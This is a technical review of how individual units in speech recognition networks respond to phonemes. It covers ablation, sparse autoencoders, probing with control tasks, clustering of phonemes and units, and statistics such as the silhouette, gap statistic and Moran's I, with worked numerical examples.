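Some of the decline is also built into the measure. The shares in each layer add up to 1, so when the share for silence rises, the total for the phonemes must fall. If silence rose from 10% to 40% of a layer's activity, the average share of the other 39 labels would fall from 2.3% to 1.5%, even if every unit's relative responses to the phonemes stayed the same. The difference between vowels and nasals is still informative, because a rise in silence lowers both. But a smaller share of activity doesn't show that the network has finished classifying a sound. Testing that would require trying to identify the phonemes from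 each layer, as the 2016 study of nonlinear transformations did.

### Are phoneme labels necessary?

The networks that Nagamine and colleagues studied learned from phoneme labels, so the labels could have caused the selectivity. Räsänen and colleagues also trained two types of network on the same speech without labels: an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input, and a deep belief network, which learns the statistics of its input one layer at a time. The table shows how often a classifier could identify the phoneme from each layer of the versions with 256 units per layer.

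| Network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep belief network | 62.0% | 59.0% | 56.7% | 55.2% | 54.6% |
| Autoencoder | 64.0% | 59.9% | 64.2% | 65.0% | 64.6% |

In the designs trained without labels, no layer improved on the raw input by more than 2.7%. The autoencoder also kept information about the speaker, since a classifier could identify the speaker's gender about 85% of the time from either its first or its last layer. The researchers concluded that phonemic invariance (similar responses to a phoneme whoever says it) depended on training with labels.

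Later work on self-supervised models limits that conclusion to the kinds of network tested earlier. In *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) found units associated with phonemes in every layer of MelHuBERT, a relative of HuBERT trained on 960 hours of speech without phoneme labels. Further training on phoneme recognition did not noticeably tighten the grouping of phonemes by the units they activate, so much of the phoneme structure was there before the model was trained with labels.

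The training task may explain the difference. An autoencoder has to reproduce everything in the sound, including the speaker's voice. A HuBERT-type model predicts which cluster a hidden stretch of audio belongs to, and that target leaves out much of the acoustic detail. Räsänen and colleagues had themselves suggested that information correlated with phonemes could replace phoneme labels.

How selective are the units that Lin and colleagues found? Each block of a transformer contains a stage that expands its list of responses and then shrinks it again, and the team studied the expanded list, which has 3,072 units. The method has three steps:

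1. At each frame, the roughly 30 units with the largest responses (the top 1%) count as active. If a unit is active in more than 1% of the frames of a phoneme, the method links it to that phoneme.
2. The phonemes fall into 15 vowels, 15 voiced consonants and 9 voiceless consonants. A unit qualifies for one of these classes if the method links it to at least 80% of the phonemes in the class.
3. A unit that qualifies for exactly one class is a "property neuron" for phonemes. The researchers repeated the analysis with each phoneme as a class of its own.

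This definition is loose. A unit linked to 13 of the 15 vowels and 11 of the 15 voiced consonants would count as specific to vowels, because 11 of 15 (73%) is below the cut-off. When each phoneme is its own class, a unit could be active in 1.1% of /p/ frames and 0.9% of the frames of every other phoneme and still count as specific to /p/. Some units also qualified for more than one property, such as phonemes and the speaker's gender. The study found broad-class units, single-phoneme units and units with several roles, but the definition doesn't guarantee that any of them is strongly selective.

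The early layers of MelHuBERT had many more phoneme-selective units than the last layer. Lin and colleagues suggested that information about phonemes is harder to access in the early layers, so identifying them takes more units. The number of selective units in a layer is thus a poor guide to how well that layer distinguishes phonemes.

### What removing a unit can show

A selectivity measure describes how a unit responds to sounds, but not how the rest of the network uses that response. Ablation tests this directly by switching off a unit or a group of units and measuring the change in output. Pruning also removes units, but usually to make the network smaller.

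The three-unit toy layer from earlier shows why a strong response is not enough.

| Unit removed | Its response | Score for /sh/ | Score for /iy/ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

A has the strongest response, but it adds equally to both scores, so removing it doesn't change the difference between them. Removing B produces a tie, although B's response is only a third as strong as A's.

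Ablation results can mislead too. If two units carry the same information, removing either one may do no harm, so both will look unnecessary. A unit that carries no information can also look necessary. Suppose a unit always responds with 0.8 and has an outgoing weight of 2. Setting its response to zero lowers the input to a unit in the next layer by 1.6 at every frame, which could cause mistakes that have nothing to do with phonemes. Replacing the response with its average instead of zero avoids this.

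To show that a network needs its /p/ units to recognise /p/, researchers would have to remove those units and check that errors on /p/ rise more than errors on similar phonemes such as /b/ and /t/. They would also have to compare this with removing the same number of randomly chosen units from the same layer, because removing almost any large enough group of units will impair recognition to some extent.

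### What happened when researchers removed units

To test whether the network needs units without a clear preference, Sim ranked its 14,336 hidden units by entropy and removed the least selective ones, a tenth of the network at a time. With up to 40% of the units removed, the network still labelled frames nearly as accurately as before. An earlier paper by Sim and Mantena found that engineers could remove up to 60% if they retrained the network afterwards. Many of the first units removed came from the fifth layer, and many more came from the sixth and seventh as pruning continued.

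This shows that many unselective units are dispensable, but not that the selective ones are necessary, because Sim did not try removing the selective units first. He also did not report the effect of removing the same number of units at random, which might do little harm too if the network has far more units than it needs.

Lin and colleagues came closer to testing whether the network needs its selective units. They removed about 80% of the units in MelHuBERT's expanded layers but kept those associated with phonemes, gender and pitch, then trained the model further. It recognized phonemes better than a version of the same size that kept the units with the largest weights. Protecting the phoneme units also helped when they pruned a version trained for phoneme recognition to about 5% of its units.

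The selective units are therefore more useful to keep than units with large weights. But the method picks units that are often among the most active, so they might be useful because they are so active, not because they respond selectively to certain phonemes. Protecting equally active units that are not phoneme-selective would distinguish between these explanations.

The team's most direct ablation tested units associated with gender in a model trained to identify speakers. Setting the outgoing weights of the units associated with male speakers to zero raised errors by 22.4 percentage points for men and 2.2 for women. Doing the same to the units associated with female speakers raised errors by 18.6 points for women and 4.1 for men. An equivalent test on phonemes would ideally show errors rising mostly for the sounds that the units prefer, but the team did not run one.

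*Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2025) extended the method to speakers and found that protecting units correlated with speaker information preserves that information during pruning. It also cites evidence that compressing feed-forward layers is especially harmful for speaker tasks, so the layers that Lin and colleagues searched may contain more information about the speaker than other parts of the network.

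Experiments on single units give a reason for caution about large effects. In *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*, Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent network to repeat words. The network received phoneme symbols, not sound, so it is not a speech recogniser. It had one recurrent layer of 128 units for taking in the word and another for producing it. The researchers switched off one unit at a time and tested each damaged network on 800 real words and 400 invented ones.

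Most of the damaged networks made errors on fewer than 20% of the words. Removing units from the input side did more harm than removing them from the output side, which suggests the input side has less redundancy. Two units stood out, and without one of them, unit 49, the network got up to 80% of the words wrong.

Ablating unit 49 caused errors because the network needed it to keep going until the end of a word. Without it, the network stopped too early, made more mistakes on longer words, and lost its earlier advantage on final phonemes. Accuracy fell about equally on real and invented words. These errors therefore don't show that unit 49 represents something essential about phonemes. An overall error rate would not have revealed the early stopping, so ablation studies have to report which errors occur as well as how many.

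### Phoneme information that no single unit carries

A layer can distinguish a phoneme even if none of its units is selective for it. Suppose one unit outputs 1 for /p/ and /b/, another outputs 1 for /p/ and /t/, and each outputs 0 for anything else. A later unit that adds the two outputs, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with zero will respond only to /p/.

Sparse autoencoders search for such combinations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's responses as a longer list in which most entries are zero, and then to reconstruct the original responses from that list:

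f = σ(W₁x + b₁),  x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here x is the layer's list of responses, x̂ is the reconstruction, and f is the longer list. Researchers call the entries of f "features", though they are not phonetic features. Each entry is a weighted combination of the layer's units, so a feature that responds only to /p/ would not show that the layer has a /p/ unit.

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) studied HuBERT and Whisper using sets of 6,144 features, with an average of 50 active at each frame. They labelled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme accounted for more than half of the frames in which the feature was active. On new recordings, at least one active feature had the correct label in 92% of frames for Whisper's last encoder layer and 89% for HuBERT's.

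Without a comparison using shuffled labels, these scores can't show how specific the features are. The rule counts a frame as correct if any active feature has the right label, even if dozens of others have the wrong one. If all 50 active features had labels chosen at random from 40 phonemes, at least one would be correct 72% of the time. This is not the actual chance level, because the real labels aren't random, some features have none, and the researchers counted only features above a threshold. A feature would also get the label /s/ even if only 51% of the frames in which it was active were /s/.

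A removal test suggests that information about a single vowel is spread across many features. Using recordings of five people saying the letters of the alphabet, the team ranked features by how well they distinguished the letter "A" from the other vowels, then removed them in order. They had to remove 1,152 features, about 19% of the total, to eliminate recognition of "A" almost completely. Recognition of the other vowels remained stable until more than 27% were gone. Some features therefore matter more for "A" than for the other vowels, but far more are involved than one would expect if each sound had a few dedicated features. However, the test used letter names, which are not always single phonemes (the name of "U", for example, begins with a consonant).

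Aparin and colleagues examined features whose activity correlated with the brain responses of people listening to speech. Many were active mostly for particular vowels, but not every time those vowels occurred, much like the /t/ units in Nagamine's network. Another feature responded to the syllable "ba", which is larger than a phoneme.

The features also depend partly on the autoencoder's random starting point. The researchers trained a second autoencoder on the same HuBERT responses and counted a feature as matched if the two versions were active in mostly the same frames. In the last layer, 3,164 of the 6,144 features (51%) had a match, but in the first layer only 419 (7%) did. A phoneme-specific feature from an early layer may therefore not reappear if someone repeats the analysis.

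## What do probes and groupings of speech sounds reveal about single units?

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a label, such as the phoneme, from all of a layer's responses at once. Researchers can also check, without a classifier, whether similar phonemes produce similar responses across the layer. Both methods can show that a layer distinguishes phonemes, but not which units do so or whether those units cluster, because layers with very different units can give the same result.

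### Training and scoring a phoneme probe

The researcher plays recordings to a trained network, keeps its weights fixed, and stores a layer's responses at every frame. The simplest probe then calculates a score for each phoneme s:

score(s) = w(s)·h + b(s)

where h is the list of responses, w(s) has one weight per unit, and b(s) is a constant. Training adjusts the weights until the correct phoneme usually gets the highest score. The researcher then measures how many frames the probe labels correctly in new recordings and compares this with a baseline, such as always guessing the most common label.

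Belinkov and Glass (2017), in *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, probed DeepSpeech2, a recogniser that converts sound to letters. The model had learned from 1,000 hours of read English without phoneme labels. It has two convolutional layers followed by seven recurrent layers of 1,760 units each. The probe had a hidden layer of 500 units and chose between 60 TIMIT labels, which are finer than phonemes. Always guessing /s/ would be right 7.25% of the time.

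Accuracy improved from the input to the first convolutional layer and fell sharply at the second. It then rose to 33.67% at the fifth recurrent layer before falling again. Belinkov and Glass concluded that the lowest layers represent phonetic information best. They suggested that the top layers of DeepSpeech2 deal more with sequences of letters, since the network has to learn, for example, that the "g" in "bought" is not pronounced /g/. In the networks trained on phoneme labels, by contrast, phonemes became easier to identify with depth.

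A smaller version of the network reached 37.77% accuracy at its third recurrent layer, although it made more word errors (15% against 12%). Phonemes can therefore be harder to identify from the recurrent layers of a better recogniser. The accuracies were low partly because the probe was given only one time step. When Belinkov and Glass added the neighbouring steps, accuracy rose by 10–15%, with a similar pattern across layers.

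They also trained probes to recognise six broad classes, such as stops, nasals and vowels. Probes on the input and the first convolutional layer again did best. Probes on the fifth recurrent layer did worse than those on the input for most classes but better for affricates, the first sounds of "chip" and "jump", perhaps because affricates take more context to recognise.

### How well does an untrained network do?

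A probe can score well on an untrained network, since random weights still pass on information about the sound. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) pointed out in *Analyzing analytical methods* that earlier studies had not reported comparisons between trained and untrained networks. These included Belinkov and Glass's study and a follow-up on English and Arabic, *Analyzing Phonetic and Graphemic Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (Belinkov, Ali and Glass, 2019), in which phonemes were easiest to identify from the middle recurrent layers.

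Chrupała and colleagues compared trained and untrained versions of three models. One was a transformer recogniser with 12 encoder layers and a word error rate of 2.6% on clean speech. Another was a recurrent recogniser with an error rate of 24.4% on spoken image captions. The third had nearly the same recurrent design but learned to match spoken captions to images. They scored the probes by relative error reduction:

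RER = (baseline error − probe error) / baseline error

By this measure, the best recurrent layers of the two DeepSpeech2 versions removed 28% and 33% of the baseline's errors.

A linear probe on single time steps did much better on the trained transformer than on the untrained one. For the image-matching model, the probe scored almost the same on the trained and untrained versions at every layer, and the recurrent recogniser showed the same overall pattern. The researchers wrote that this probe alone would have led them to conclude that learning had only a weak effect on how the recurrent models encoded phonemes.

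They attribute the difference to how the networks handle time. A recurrent layer with random weights mixes the current sound with the sounds just before it, and this context can help a probe. An untrained transformer layer combines all the time steps at random, which adds nothing useful. DeepSpeech2's recurrent layers also mix neighbouring sounds, so some of its 33.67% may come from its design rather than its training.

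The gap between trained and untrained recurrent models widened when the researchers averaged each unit's responses over a whole recording and trained a probe to predict which phonemes occurred in it. But averaging pushed the untrained models' responses towards zero, which made them uninformative. Part of the wider gap may therefore come from this effect of averaging.

*Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025) compared a random network with self-supervised speech models trained on different languages. Phoneme-like sounds were easier to identify when the test language matched the training language, and this advantage appeared around layers 4 to 6. A random network has no training language, so the advantage must come from learning. Training can also make information harder to read, since the French model did worse than a random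 one in layers 11 and 12.

### Could the probe have learned the task by itself?

A probe with enough weights can memorise labels that the network itself does not represent. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, a language model for text, using two tasks. The first was to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the second, a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random. Each word kept its label wherever it occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which label went with which word.

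| Probe | Real task | Control task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference the probe's "selectivity", which is unrelated to the selectivity of a unit. All three probes did equally well on the real task, but the large one could have done so mostly by memorising. The control also changed which layer looked better. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had the larger difference (31.4 against 26.0).

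The same concern applies to the 500-unit hidden layer in Belinkov and Glass's probe, although they found similar trends across the speech recognition network's layers with a linear probe.

Giving each phoneme a random new label, such as 7 for /p/ and 12 for /s/, doesn't work as a control task, because a probe that can tell the phonemes apart will learn the new labels just as easily. Shuffling the labels of all frames doesn't measure memorisation either, because nothing the probe learns from the training frames will help it with the test frames.

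A better approach is to design the control around whatever shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes that predict success or failure from a language model's internal states. The probes could have scored well by detecting only how far along the chain of reasoning a state was. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate, and the real probes still beat the control.

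Recurrent layers retain traces of the preceding sound, and /t/ is common after /s/, so a probe could predict /t/ from the preceding /s/ alone. Shuffling labels only among frames that follow an /s/ would keep /t/ just as common in that position but break the link between the labels and the current sound. A probe that does better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones must be using information about the current phoneme.

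A probe's accuracy on a control task depends on the network's responses as well as on the probe's ability to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers replaced a trained language model with a random one.

### Using probes to find a few units

A linear probe has a weight for every unit, and the units with the largest weights are candidates for the network's phoneme units. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) used probe weights to select units in text models. The researchers trained a probe on all the units, ranked the units by weight, and retrained the probe on only the top few. They then added more units from the ranking until the accuracy was close to the full probe's.

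In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained sparse probes, which could use at most k units to detect one property of a text. They tested more than 100 properties in seven language models. In the early layers, many properties depended on combinations of units that each responded to unrelated things. Some units in the middle layers seemed dedicated to a single property, such as whether the text was Python code.

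A sparse probe with k = 1 tests how well a single unit detects a phoneme. Suppose the six English stops are equally common and a unit responds to all of them and nothing else. As a detector of /p/, it finds every /p/, but only one in six of its detections is correct. Gurnee and colleagues explain that this combination can mean the unit represents something more general than the property being tested. The result also depends on the comparison sounds, and the same unit will look like a perfect /p/ detector if the other sounds in the test are all vowels.

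A unit's weight in a probe is a poor guide to its importance for two reasons. First, as with connections inside the network, a unit with larger responses needs a smaller weight to have the same effect. Second, training can divide the weight among units with the same responses. Suppose ten units respond identically, and only to /p/. A common way of training probes penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest when the ten units share the total weight equally. Each then gets a tenth of the total and may rank below a less selective unit that has no duplicates.

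Sparse probes have a similar problem. Once a probe includes one of the ten units, the other nine add no information, so the probe will select a different kind of unit next. Ten units with the same preference are what a cluster of units with similar selectivity profiles would look like, so a sparse probe could find one member of a cluster and miss the rest.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested a ranking that doesn't need a probe. For each unit, they added up the differences between its average responses to every pair of labels:

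r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

where q(z) is the unit's average response to label z. With phonemes as labels, the ten identical units would all get the same score. The size of a unit's responses still affects its rank, however.

Antverg and Belinkov compared this ranking, which uses no probe, with two that came from probes, using grammatical properties in nine languages. In some cases, one type of probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than another type did with its own best ranking. A probe's accuracy on its top units therefore reflects the probe as much as the units. They also changed the responses of top-ranked units and measured the effect on the model's predictions. The ranking without a probe was better at finding units that the model used, although it did not excel at finding units that helped a probe.

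### Grouping phonemes by the responses they produce

*Inferring phonemic classes from CNN activation maps using clustering techniques* (Pellegrini and Mouysset, 2016) tested, without training a probe, whether phonemes form groups in a French speech recogniser. The network had two convolutional layers and three dense layers of 1,024 units, and had learned to recognise 33 phonemes from 100 hours of newspaper readings. For each phoneme, the researchers recorded every layer's responses to 100 examples. They then used software to sort the 3,300 examples into 33 clusters by similarity and labelled each cluster with its most common phoneme.

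They scored the clusters with the F-measure, which combines the share of a cluster's examples that belong to its phoneme with the share of that phoneme's examples that ended up in the cluster. The score rose from 34% at the first convolutional layer to 74% at the last dense layer. But the researchers used only examples that the network classified correctly. This probably raised the scores, especially in the last layer, whose responses feed directly into the classification.

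When the researchers let the software set the number of clusters, one method produced seven, which mostly matched standard phonetic classes. For example, one cluster contained 92% of the nasal consonants and another contained 68% of the stops. The consonants /l/ and /R/ were spread over several clusters. A second method produced 17 clusters and split the stops into three groups, one with /b/, /d/ and /g/, one with only /t/, and one with /p/ and /k/. The number of groups therefore depended on the method as well as on the network.

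In *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech*, Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała (2017) studied a model that matches images to spoken descriptions. It isn't a speech recogniser, and it learned from synthetic speech, which is easier to process than natural speech. To test whether the model distinguished phonemes, they gave it three syllables at a time, such as "be", "me" and "my", and checked whether its response to "my" was closer to its response to "me", which has the same consonant, than to its response to "be". Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

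| Responses compared | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sound input | 0.72 |
| Convolutional layer | 0.73 |
| Recurrent layer 1 | 0.83 |
| Recurrent layer 2 | 0.84 |
| Recurrent layer 3 | 0.80 |
| Recurrent layer 4 | 0.77 |
| Recurrent layer 5 | 0.75 |
| Final summary of the sentence | 0.67 |

The team then averaged the responses to each phoneme and built a tree by repeatedly joining the most similar phonemes or groups. They cut the tree into six groups and compared these with six standard classes, such as stops and vowels, using the adjusted Rand index. This index counts the pairs of phonemes that are together in both groupings and corrects for chance:

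ARI = (pairs together in both − number expected by chance) / (maximum − number expected by chance)

Suppose the standard classes are {/p/, /b/}, {/s/, /z/} and {/m/, /n/}, but grouping the sounds by the network's responses gives {/p/, /b/, /m/}, {/s/, /z/} and {/n/}. The six sounds form 15 pairs. Three pairs share a standard class and four share a network group, so the number expected to share both by chance is 3 × 4 / 15 = 0.8. The formula uses the average of three and four, 3.5, as the maximum. Two pairs share both, so the index is (2 − 0.8) / (3.5 − 0.8) = 0.44. Perfect agreement gives 1, and random groups give about 0.

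In the model, the index fell from the sound input to the convolutional layer, then rose markedly at the first recurrent layer. That recurrent layer's tree largely matched the standard classes, although it mixed /b/ and /g/ with vowels made with rounded lips.

Both studies group phonemes rather than units, so a cluster of stops doesn't show whether any single unit prefers stops. Phoneme groups can also form without acoustic input. Dager and colleagues found separate regions for vowels and consonants in their word-repetition network, which received only phoneme symbols. The network could have learned the distinction from the order of phonemes in words.

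### Why these results do not locate units

Probe accuracy and the distances between phonemes cannot show how individual units respond. For example, suppose two units give average responses of (1, 0) to phoneme A and (0, 1) to phoneme B. Rotating these points by 45 degrees around the origin changes each unit's responses but not the distance between the phonemes.

| | Response to A | Response to B | Distance between A and B |
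|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 |
| After rotation | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 |

Before the rotation, each unit responds to one phoneme. Afterwards, the second unit responds to both phonemes with 0.71, so it no longer distinguishes them. A linear probe does equally well before and after the rotation because its weights can rotate too. If R is the rotation, w the probe's weights and h the responses, then (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h, so every example's score stays the same.

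The same calculation with four units shows that a rotation can remove clusters of units.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original response to A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Original response to B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated response to A | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Rotated response to B | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |

The original units form two pairs, and the two units in each pair have the same selectivity profile. After the rotation, all four profiles differ, and if they were plotted as arrows, neighbouring arrows would be 45 degrees apart. The distance between the phonemes is 2 both before and after the rotation, so any method that relies only on straight-line distances between phonemes, including the tree that Alishahi and colleagues built, would give the same result for both layers.

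Some methods are affected by a rotation. One of Pellegrini and Mouysset's clustering methods measured distance by adding up the absolute differences for each unit. In the two-unit example, the rotation reduces this distance from 2 to 1.41. But such a method still only groups phonemes and doesn't identify the units that separate them.

The rotated layers are more plausible in some parts of a network than in others. They contain negative responses, which ReLU units can't produce. Gurnee and colleagues note that applying a nonlinear function to each unit separately makes individual units more likely to have a meaning of their own. This argument applies to the part of the transformer where Lin and colleagues looked for phoneme units. It doesn't apply to the list of numbers that all transformer layers share, so there is less reason to expect single entries in that list to stand for phonemes. A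 probe on a transformer layer's output usually reads this list, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence for phoneme-selective units.

*I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) found this kind of structure in a real network, the text model LLaMA 3.2. One component, with 64 dimensions, was particularly important to how the model represents pronunciation. Similar phonemes pointed in similar directions in this space, but the individual dimensions were hard to interpret. For a single word, a few dimensions accounted for much of the component's output, but each of the 64 was among those few for at least one word.

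### When a phoneme's direction changes with its position

If a network represents phonemes as directions, a unit's apparent preference may also depend on where in the word the phoneme occurs. Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, studied this in the word-repetition network that Dager and colleagues built. To repeat "gum" rather than "mug", the network has to store the order of the phonemes as well as their identities.

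The researchers measured how much each new phoneme changed the network's internal state, a list of 256 numbers:

Δz(i) = z(i) − z(i−1)

where z(i) is the state after phoneme i. An earlier proposal, the onion hypothesis, holds that the direction of this change represents the phoneme and its size represents the position. The changes did get smaller later in the word. But the direction for a given phoneme also turned: it was similar at neighbouring positions and close to a right angle at distant ones. Momeni and colleagues called this combination of shrinking and turning the spiral hypothesis.

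To test whether the network uses this pattern, they edited its state to replace one phoneme with another, for example turning "ant" into "ast", and checked whether it produced the new sequence. They also compared the two hypotheses with a method that assumes a separate set of directions for each position.

| Method | Real word to invented word | Invented word to real word |
|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position (best version) | 17.3% | 22.7% |
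| Onion | 63.1% | 90.1% |
| Spiral | 72.3% | 92.7% |

The spiral method outperformed the onion method despite having fewer parameters, and its advantage was largest late in the word. These edits are stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because they change what the network produces. But the team tested only one network, and its input was phoneme symbols, so a recogniser that works from sound may represent phonemes differently.

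The team also analysed recordings from 59 electrodes on the superior temporal gyrus of people listening to sentences. The changes in brain response became smaller later in a word, and their directions separated consonants from vowels. The recordings contained too few repetitions of the same phoneme at different positions to test whether the directions turned.

If the direction that represents a phoneme turns as the word progresses, that would affect how researchers measure selectivity. After a quarter turn, for example, /m/ could activate one unit at the start of a word and a different unit near the end. Like two /t/ units that respond in different contexts, these units could have the same selectivity profile without ever responding to the same /m/. Calculating a separate profile for each position in the word would distinguish them.

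## How can the clustering of units be scored?

Researchers can score clustering without a spatial layout by comparing the units' selectivity profiles and testing whether these fall into groups. If the units do have a layout, researchers can test whether neighbouring units respond to the same phonemes. The methods below come from studies of brain recordings, or of networks that process images, text or general sounds. None of these studies scored phoneme-responsive units in a speech recogniser.

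### Choosing a distance between profiles

Cosine similarity ignores how strongly a unit responds overall, but a high resting level can make units with different preferences score as similar. Suppose two sigmoid units respond to /p/, /t/ and /s/ with (0.9, 0.8, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.8, 0.9). The first prefers /p/ and the second prefers /s/, yet their cosine similarity is 0.995. Pearson correlation, which subtracts each unit's average response first, gives −0.5.

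Correlation has the opposite weakness, because it enlarges tiny preferences. A unit that responds with (0.500, 0.501, 0.500) correlates perfectly with one that responds with (0, 1, 0). Researchers who use correlation should first drop units whose preferences don't reappear in a second set of recordings.

### The silhouette score

A clustering algorithm such as k-means sorts units into k groups, where the researcher chooses k. The silhouette score then measures how well each unit fits its group:

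s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the unit's average distance to the other members of its group, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. A score near 1 means the unit is much closer to its own group, and a negative score means it is closer to another one. Researchers usually report the average over all units.

A high average doesn't prove that groups exist. The six invented units in the first section formed an even gradation, with responses to each stop of 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0, and the reverse for each fricative. If k-means splits them in the middle into two groups of three, the third unit has straight-line distances of 4 and 8 to the others in its own group and 4, 8 and 12 to the units in the other group. So a is 6, b is 8 and s is 0.25. The table compares the average for these six units with the average for six units that do form two groups.

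| Responses to each stop | Average silhouette |
|---|---|
| 10, 8, 6 and 4, 2, 0 (even gradation) | 0.51 |
| 10, 9, 8 and 2, 1, 0 (two groups) | 0.83 |

The gradation scores 0.51 although it has no gap anywhere. Trying other values of k doesn't reveal the problem, because three groups of two score 0.42 and a researcher who picks the highest score will report two groups. The silhouette needs at least two groups, so it can never favour a single group. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025), which sorted the image patches that activate a single unit, tried two to five groups and set the score to zero only if no division had a positive average, a test the gradation would pass easily.

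### Separate groups or a continuous spread?

To judge whether a silhouette of 0.51 indicates real groups, researchers can compare it with scores from artificial data that contain no groups. The scores from many such data sets form a null distribution, the values a statistic takes when the effect is absent. *Temporal sequences of brain activity at rest are constrained by white matter* (2018) made this comparison for brain scans, although it grouped moments of activity rather than parts of the brain. Its artificial data kept each region's pattern over time but broke the relationships between regions. The real data's average silhouette was only 0.047 higher, but with about 27,600 data points, that difference produced a t-value of 115.

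The gap statistic includes such a comparison in its formula:

Gap(k) = average of log W(k) for artificial units − log W(k) for the real units

W(k) is the sum of the squared distances between each unit and the centre of its group. It falls as k rises even when the units aren't clustered, so the test is whether it falls further for the real units than for the artificial ones. The usual rule is to choose the smallest k whose gap is at least as large as the gap for k + 1 minus an allowance for random variation. This rule can give k = 1, which means there is no evidence in the data for dividing the units into groups.

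In the example, splitting the gradation in two reduces W from 280 to 64, a factor of 4.4. Separating the two real groups reduces it from 400 to 16, a factor of 25. If many units lie evenly along a line, cutting it in half reduces W by a factor of 4, so the gradation's factor of 4.4 is close to that of a line with no groups.

That conclusion depends on using artificial units that also lie along a line. The simplest version of the gap statistic draws the response to each phoneme independently. With four phonemes, the artificial units fill a four-dimensional box, and the best split reduces W by only about 19%, so the gradation's 77% reduction would look like strong evidence for two groups. Phoneme profiles are especially prone to this error because a unit that responds to /b/ often responds to /d/ too.

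A test called ePAIRS, which neuroscientists use to distinguish groups of neurons from a continuous spread, keeps these correlations. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* describes the steps:

1. For each neuron, find the three others with the most similar response profiles and take the median angle between their profiles and its own.
2. Draw artificial neurons from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same variances and correlations as the real ones, and measure their angles in the same way.
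3. Compare the two sets of angles with a rank-sum test.

Smaller angles among the real neurons mean they form tighter clumps than a continuous spread would. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* first summarised each neuron's activity in 26 numbers that captured 98% of the variance. For a speech recogniser, the input could be each unit's average responses to 40 phonemes.

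Researchers should report the angles as well as the p-value. If the median angle between nearest neighbours is 24 degrees for the real units and 30 for the artificial ones, the real units are a fifth closer than expected. A Gaussian is a poor model of ReLU units, which cannot give negative responses and may average close to zero for many phonemes. Their profiles could differ from the artificial ones for that reason alone.

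### Do the same groups reappear?

Groups that depend on random variation in the recordings should change when the recordings do. Researchers can split the speakers into two halves, calculate and cluster the profiles separately for each half, and use the adjusted Rand index to compare the two groupings.

*Characterization of Visual Object Representations in Rat Primary Visual Cortex* (2018) used the silhouette to tune its clustering algorithms and then the adjusted Rand index to compare the results with known labels. There are no known labels for the groups of units in a speech recogniser, so researchers have to compare the groups found in one half of the recordings with those found in the other. They can use the same split for the silhouette by forming the groups on one half and scoring them on the other, where chance fluctuations from the first half are unlikely to recur.

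Agreement between halves of the data shows that the grouping is reproducible, but not that the groups are separate. If the units vary evenly along a continuum and k-means splits them at the midpoint both times, the adjusted Rand index is still at its maximum of 1.

The time window used to measure responses can also change the groups. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* used silhouettes and adjusted mutual information, another measure of agreement between groupings, to argue that neurons fall into categories. The categories appeared in several time windows, but in the window just after an offer, the best agreement came with fewer clusters. A speech study could run the same check with windows around the closure and release of a stop consonant.

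Comparing two training runs is harder, because the units of the two networks don't correspond by number. Researchers can take the group centres from the first network, assign each unit of the second network to the nearest centre, then cluster the second network on its own and compare the two groupings of its units. This avoids matching individual units by their profiles, which would build some of the agreement into the comparison. However, a gradation would again score well if k-means cut it at the same point in both networks.

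### Moran's I

Once units have positions, the most common clustering score is Moran's I, which geographers use to test whether neighbouring places have similar values:

I = (N / W) × Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here N is the number of units, xᵢ is the selectivity of unit i for one phoneme, and x̄ is the average selectivity over all units. The weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if units i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of the weights. A pair of neighbours adds to the score if both are above average or both are below, and subtracts from it if one is above and the other below.

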